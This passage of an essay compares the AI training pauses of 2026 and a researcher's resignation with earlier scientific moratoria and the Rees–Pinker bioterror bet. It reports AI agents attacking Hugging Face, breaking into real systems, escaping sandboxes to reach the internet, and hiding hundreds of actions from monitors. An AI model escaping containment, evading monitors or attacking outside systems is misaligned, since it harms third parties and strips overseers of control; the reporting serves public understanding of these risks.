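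Jacob Coxon gave up more money than the researchers who had earlier left Google over safety, who had worked there for years and presumably kept their shares. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he would have received his first shares after six. He still has a financial interest in the industry because he owns part of OpenAI.

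In interviews quoted by International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he said that existing models might at worst do a lot of damage by hacking, and that the danger to humanity's survival would come from a system that improved itself faster than people could supervise it. He had not seen Anthropic cut corners on safety, but he expected competition to force it to.

Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in a public reply to Coxon, in which he agreed with Coxon about what people at Anthropic believe. But Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he works on preventing the disaster he fears. He may think that less careful people would take over if he left. Someone who knew only that Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed might conclude that they disagreed about the danger.

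### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI made its first pauses after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its leading models in research projects where they could execute code or reach the internet. It later began a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) on models it meant to release.

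Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had become the second of the leading companies to disclose a pause. Its models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. In most cases, an outside tester had left internet access open by mistake.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades the company made after July had not been enough.

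| Company and date | What it paused | How long | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Training, with more monitoring; its largest planned run stayed on hold |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning; outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Several weeks for the training | The tests and most of the training by 31 August |
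| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Training on 1 October, with internet access blocked |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Planned for January 2027 |

None of these pauses stopped all of a company's work. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the August pauses, concludes that both companies halted only the work they could not trust. Anthropic released a new model the day after it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its account of what it had stopped.

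But the pauses involved substantial security work. OpenAI says its new monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches. During the September pause, the company set teams of AI agents to break out of its sandboxes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. They had not checked the company's repairs when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared in October.

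Anthropic's November delay differs from the others because no accident prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had decided to require better safeguards before training a more capable model (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). Dozens of engineers moved from improving models to working on safety and security. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), pretraining would begin in January at the earliest. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said the delay could be extended.

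The earlier pauses are good evidence that both companies feared another break-in, which could bring lawsuits and new laws. They are weaker evidence that the companies feared extinction, since a company indifferent to it would still have reason to stop its agents from attacking other firms. The November delay is better evidence of a longer-term worry, although six weeks is short for a danger that some of the company's own staff considered more than 10% likely.

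### Who could stop, who paid and who followed

| Work | Who could stop it | Who paid for stopping | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | A few research groups | Physicists who risked losing credit | Most agreed; Joliot-Curie refused |
| The atomic bomb, 1944 | The American government | Rotblat | No |
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Biologists, with help from journals and funders | Biologists, in lost months | Yes in open research; not in Soviet weapons work |
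| Altered bird flu, 2012–13 | Influenza researchers, and later their funders | Influenza researchers, in lost time | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | A small number of laboratories | Researchers who dropped projects | Too early to say, since nobody is close to making one |
| AI training, 2026 | Company executives | The companies; Coxon, in shares | Partly, and mostly after accidents of their own |

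Berg succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he asked for less. He wanted scientists to pause a few kinds of experiment for some months, until a meeting that was already planned, while Szilard wanted physicists to give up open publication indefinitely. Berg was also at the centre of his field, whereas Szilard had no job. Szilard saw that giving up publication would hurt young physicists most, because they had not yet made their names, and he suggested, without success, that the government compensate them.

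AI researchers are in a weaker position than either man's colleagues. A biologist in 1974 could decide which experiments to run in her own lab, but Coxon could stop only his own work, and Anthropic could replace him. The people who can halt a training run answer to investors. Anthropic has also expressed a concern similar to Joliot-Curie's fear of being beaten. Prothom Alo reports that earlier in 2026 the company had dropped a promise to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that a company that paused alone would leave the field to less cautious rivals.

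The pauses have not yet tested that argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in August, but each had its own security failures to deal with. Within hours of Amodei's November announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but UA.News reports no matching delay. A longer Chinese version of its article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, adds that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, sees no need for the industry to slow down.

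A joint pause might also be illegal, because a court may treat competing companies that agree to produce less as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether an agreed slowdown would be lawful. Neither Szilard nor Berg faced this legal risk, but it is one reason the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" turned to the government.

### Whether the warnings are advertising

Some sceptics still suspect that AI companies' warnings about extinction are marketing, and the sums at stake are now very large. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026. Business Today gives the usual reply, that telling people your product may kill them is not an obvious way to sell it.

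The reply is weaker than it looks, because the warnings reach several audiences. They may put off a hospital choosing software but suggest to an investor that the product will change everything. Politicians may respond with rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking such rules. The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, and that business loses influence once the public starts to care about an issue.

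If the warnings were advertising, executives should sound calmer in private than in public. Coxon says that senior people instead tone down their fears for the press. He is a single witness who has broken with the company, and internal messages released in a court case would be much better evidence.

State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* notes that Anthropic now had to put its warnings before the financial regulator, in the prospectus that a company must publish before selling shares. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, but a warning there is only weak evidence of sincerity, because companies also get into trouble for leaving risks out, so their lawyers include every risk they can think of. Leaving out extinction would have been strong evidence against Anthropic's sincerity.

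Actions that involve a real sacrifice are better evidence of how seriously people take a danger. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced its six-week delay. The delay may not have caused the rise, because the company also joined a major share index that day and a broker recommended the stock. Still, shareholders evidently didn't see the delay as a serious loss. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down suits the AI companies, since each new model costs far more than the last. A delay that lost Anthropic important customers to a rival would be stronger evidence.

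Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would slow his own company, Anthropic, and he says the law should apply only to companies at or near the front of AI development. He hasn't said where the threshold should be, however, and a low one would also cover smaller competitors.

The accusation that warnings about AI are advertising is most plausible for company statements. It is less plausible for Yoshua Bengio, who works at a university, or for Hinton since he left Google, and it doesn't apply to Alan Turing, who spoke of machines taking control before there was an AI industry. Coxon gave up shares to give a warning. Sincere warnings can still be wrong. Szilard and Berg both believed what they said, and Szilard was right about the bomb, but Berg's altered bacteria proved much less dangerous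 than he had feared.

### A bet on a biological disaster

Martin Rees ranked biology so high because a few people could cause a disaster with it. On the Long Bets website he predicted that one case of bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, with the six months beginning by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017, for $400, with the winnings going to charity.

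Pinker argued that capable bioterrorists are rare and that a kind of extreme event that has never happened is unlikely to start happening now. Rees replied that averages mislead when rare events cause most of the damage. Both accepted that pandemics have a thick tail, meaning that huge disasters are unlikely but not astronomically so. Rees said he fervently hoped to lose their bet.

Covid-19 then killed about 1.8 million people in 2020 by the official count, well above Rees's threshold. The terms of the bet excluded natural pandemics, so Rees had won if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Pinker had won if it passed to people from animals.

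Rees and Pinker discussed their bet in the first week of January 2021. Most experts thought Covid-19 had a natural origin, which would have given Pinker the money, but the two agreed at once that they could not rule out a lab leak and postponed the decision. The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021) declared Rees the winner anyway. The science writer Ridley had expected Rees to pay but thought that would be the wrong result.

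By June 2021 Rees and Pinker thought they might never settle their bet, given the state of the science and the secrecy of the Chinese authorities. Four years later an expert group at the World Health Organization still could not rule out a laboratory accident as the origin of Covid-19, although it found more support for an animal origin. China had not supplied the records the group had asked for.

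The stake in Rees and Pinker's bet was too small to reveal much about how firmly either man believed his own prediction, and even a clear result would not have shown whether biology could end humanity. But they had agreed on a number, a date and a list of causes, which most people who argue about these dangers never do. They had not decided how to settle the bet if a million people died and nobody could establish why.
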